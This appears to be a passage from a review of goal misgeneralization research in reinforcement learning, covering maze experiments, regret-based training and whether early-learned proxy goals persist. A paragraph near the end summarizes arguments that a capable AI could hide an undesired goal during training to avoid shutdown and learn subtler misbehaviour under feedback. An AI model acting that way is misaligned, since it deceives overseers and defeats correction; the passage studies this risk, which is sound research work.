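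Their theorem links q to how thoroughly training optimizes the reward. Suppose the return, which is the total reward with later rewards discounted, is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If q ≤ ε, at least one policy that meets this standard is optimal for the proxy everywhere. If a share β of deployment levels is distinguishing, this policy's return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

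An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so it loses at most q on average. With q = 0.001, its return is within 0.001 of the best, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best could still produce this agent. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not that training will produce an agent that pursues the proxy rather than the cheese.

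To see which policy training finds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained convolutional networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. They trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests, and varied the share of distinguishing levels, q, from 0.00001 to 0.1. With ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy unless q was around 0.1. In Cheese on a Dish, a q of 0.01 was enough to prevent this. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

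The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, six input channels give the position of the dish and only one gives the position of the cheese. When each had one channel, ordinary training was somewhat robust even at small q, and adding dish channels made it significantly less robust. Something similar would happen in a linear classifier with perfectly correlated features. If one feature appears as six identical copies and another of the same size appears once, gradient descent from zero gives all seven inputs the same weight, so the copies together contribute six times as much as the other feature.

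### Longer training and regret-based training

In a further experiment on Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training from 200 million to 1,500 million steps, with three random seeds per setting. At q = 0.001, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower values of q, further training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, ordinary training had not reduced misgeneralization as much as most of the regret-based methods described below did within 200 million. The overall benefit of longer training was slight. The researchers consider it consistent with their theorem, since more training should lower ε.

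The result at low shares doesn't show that the early goal is permanent, because these agents encountered very few distinguishing levels. In each round of training, the agents play 256 newly generated levels for 128 steps each. At q = 0.001, 200 million steps include about 1,600 distinguishing levels. At q = 0.0001, 1.5 billion steps include about 1,200. If the number of distinguishing levels determines when the agent changes, an agent at the lower share would need more than 2 billion steps to change. An early goal that disappears slowly would look the same in this experiment as one that never disappears. In the XOR task, too, the estimated delay increased at small q mostly because minority examples became rarer.

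Regret-based training makes distinguishing levels more common. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the best achievable return minus the return the policy gets. In the idealized version, an adversary always picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. A perfect policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in expected return on any mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally.

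The practical methods approximate such an adversary. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also adds slightly edited copies of these levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization at q = 0.01, where ordinary training did not, and some worked at even lower shares. When ACCEL could calculate the best achievable return exactly, it was robust in all three games at every positive share tested. At q = 0, it worked only if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

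ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate the best achievable return on a level from the highest return the agent had obtained there. An agent rarely gets a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so this estimate understates its regret on them. Picking the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret doesn't solve the problem either. In Cheese in the Corner, doing so filled about 80% of the store with mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese.

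Regret-based training needs more computation per step because it also evaluates candidate levels. A run of 200 million steps took about 80 minutes on one GPU, compared with 40 minutes for ordinary training. At that speed, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training would take about five hours, so the regret-based methods still needed less computation for this purpose.

The approach resembles group DRO but doesn't require group labels. Memorization is probably why group DRO's advantage faded on photographs, and it should be less of a problem in these mazes because training keeps generating new levels.

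### Where agents differ from classifiers

The proxy goal corresponds closely to a shortcut feature, and levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior correspond to minority examples. As in gradient starvation, when pursuing the proxy already yields nearly all the available reward, little gradient is left for learning the intended goal. This second parallel holds only partly, because policy gradients respond to mistakes differently from gradients in supervised learning.

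Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions and earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses the right one. If its margin m is the log-odds of the right action, it chooses that action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to m is p(1 − p). For large positive margins, this is close to e^(−m), as is the magnitude of the logistic loss's slope. For large negative margins, however, the slope of the expected reward is close to zero, while the logistic loss's slope has a magnitude close to 1. At m = −4, the magnitudes are 0.018 for the expected reward and 0.98 for the logistic loss. An agent that is confidently wrong rarely tries the right action, so it seldom finds out that this action earns more.

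The four-point dataset shows how much this can matter. Take B = 10 and q = 0.1, and replace the logistic loss with the expected reward, so that

da/dt = B² · [(1 − q)·p₊(1 − p₊) − q·p₋(1 − p₋)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the right action on majority and minority examples. Early on, the two groups no longer balance at a finite value of a, because the minority's force shrinks along with the majority's. With the logistic loss, the classifier got the minority right at about t = 10. With the expected reward, a is 11.1 and the stable contribution w is 0.14 at t = 10³, and they are 17.9 and 0.24 at t = 10⁶. The agent still makes the wrong choice on nearly every minority example. The shortcut's contribution begins to fall only when w reaches 1.1. By then a is about 51, which would take far longer than any real training run.

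The maximum-margin solution is the same in both cases, but the agent doesn't get close to it. Real agents should do better than this calculation suggests, because PPO usually runs with Adam, which enlarges small gradients, and with a bonus for randomness that keeps the agent trying other actions. Still, the calculation shows that results about displacement in classifiers don't automatically apply to agents. The margin theorems for classifiers assume a fixed set of training examples and a loss that penalizes errors strongly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete theory of the inductive biases of deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

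An agent's behaviour also affects what data it learns from. In the Tree Gridworld of Shah, Varma and colleagues, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It learns continually, and the environment never resets. At first the agent is so unskilled that chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes competent, it usually cuts down every tree, and its reward stays near zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to spare the trees when few are left, and both the trees and the reward recover. Longer training corrected the proxy here because the agent's failure produced experience that distinguished chopping as fast as possible from chopping sustainably. When trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover.

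It is also harder to say what an agent relies on. A shortcut is a feature of the input, but researchers have to infer a goal from behaviour, and several goals may fit. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to go right. But the agent's critic, the component that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The agent's policy and critic had learned different proxies, so no single quantity would show how longer training changes the agent's goal.

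Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares how likely an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward with how likely it is if the agent is following an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing agent was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent with a capability failure. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. Behavioural tests measure whether an agent relies on a feature, so they can miss features it represents but doesn't use. An agent that runs past the coin may still represent the coin's position, just as the Waterbirds networks still represented the birds they misclassified.

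### Whether early goals last

*Path dependence* is the extent to which a trained system depends on the order and accidents of its training, as well as on the data and the reward. Strong path dependence may make a proxy learned early permanent, whereas if path dependence is weak, further training should replace the proxy with whatever goal the reward and the network jointly favour.

Elliott and colleagues provide evidence that training can replace an early goal. They used a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, with the cheese placed at random in 40% to 70% of training levels and in the top left corner in the rest. The agents first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on a shortest path, and later switched to going straight to the cheese. These policies were stable for long periods,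 and the switches between them were abrupt. In one run, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced an agent that sought the corner. Elliott and colleagues argue that a later policy can use a different algorithm instead of refining an earlier one.

However, the corner was the wrong place to go in about half of these levels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when exceptions are rare. Their theory suggests that the switch would then take much longer. It describes an idealized Bayesian learner that weighs a policy's regret G against its complexity λ, which is roughly the number of parameters the policy effectively uses. After n episodes, the learner still prefers a simple policy to a better but more complex one if

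λ_complex − λ_simple > (n/ln n)·(G_simple − G_complex).

The average complexity estimates were 126 for the corner-seeking phase and 329 for the cheese-seeking phase. If seeking the corner loses half of the return on distinguishing levels, the difference in regret is 0.5q, and the Bayesian learner switches to seeking the cheese after about 43,000 episodes for q = 0.1, after 6.3 million for q = 0.001, and never for q = 0. These figures are illustrative, since Elliott and colleagues do not claim that gradient training matches the Bayesian learner in such detail. But the order of a given set of episodes does not affect this learner, so a proxy can last a long time without path dependence.

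*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence that early goals persist. Brown and Young trained agents for 3 million steps to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them for another 3 million steps to reach a second object. They tested 108 such agents by having them choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents still valued features of the first object even if the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned to value the new feature less. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

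A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both equally until the total is 1. An agent trained on a red diamond values red and diamonds at 0.5 each. If it then trains on a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so red rises to 0.75 and crosses only to 0.25. Training on the red cross alone would have given both 0.5. Diamonds stay at 0.5 because none appear in the second stage, so training does not penalize valuing them. For diamonds, the second stage is like training with q = 0.

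The order of the stages mattered less than this example might suggest. The full model's average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored the order and 0.204 for one that used only the last stage. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation. Each agent was trained with a single random seed, and the runs were short, so the experiment doesn't show whether early values would fade with much more training.

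Other arguments for lock-in concern more capable systems. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. It behaves exactly as intended during training, so no training example penalizes the undesired goal, and further training of the same kind gives no reason to change it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that training on human feedback would reward future systems for hiding such goals, and that penalizing misbehaviour may teach them subtler forms of it.

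Ngo and colleagues also explain why general improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse. Suppose an agent plans with one model that predicts the effects of its actions and another that predicts reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the first model makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Longer training could then do more harm without changing the goal. The maze experiments don't test either argument, because their agents show no sign of knowing that they are being trained.

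Both sides can agree that a proxy may last indefinitely if training never penalizes it, but they differ on what happens when training penalizes it rarely. One could test this by training an agent without distinguishing levels until it reliably follows the dish, then training both it and a new agent at q = 0.01. If the first agent still followed the dish long after the new one had learned to go to the cheese, that would be evidence of lock-in. If both learned to go to the cheese after a similar number of distinguishing levels, the early goal would have had little lasting effect.
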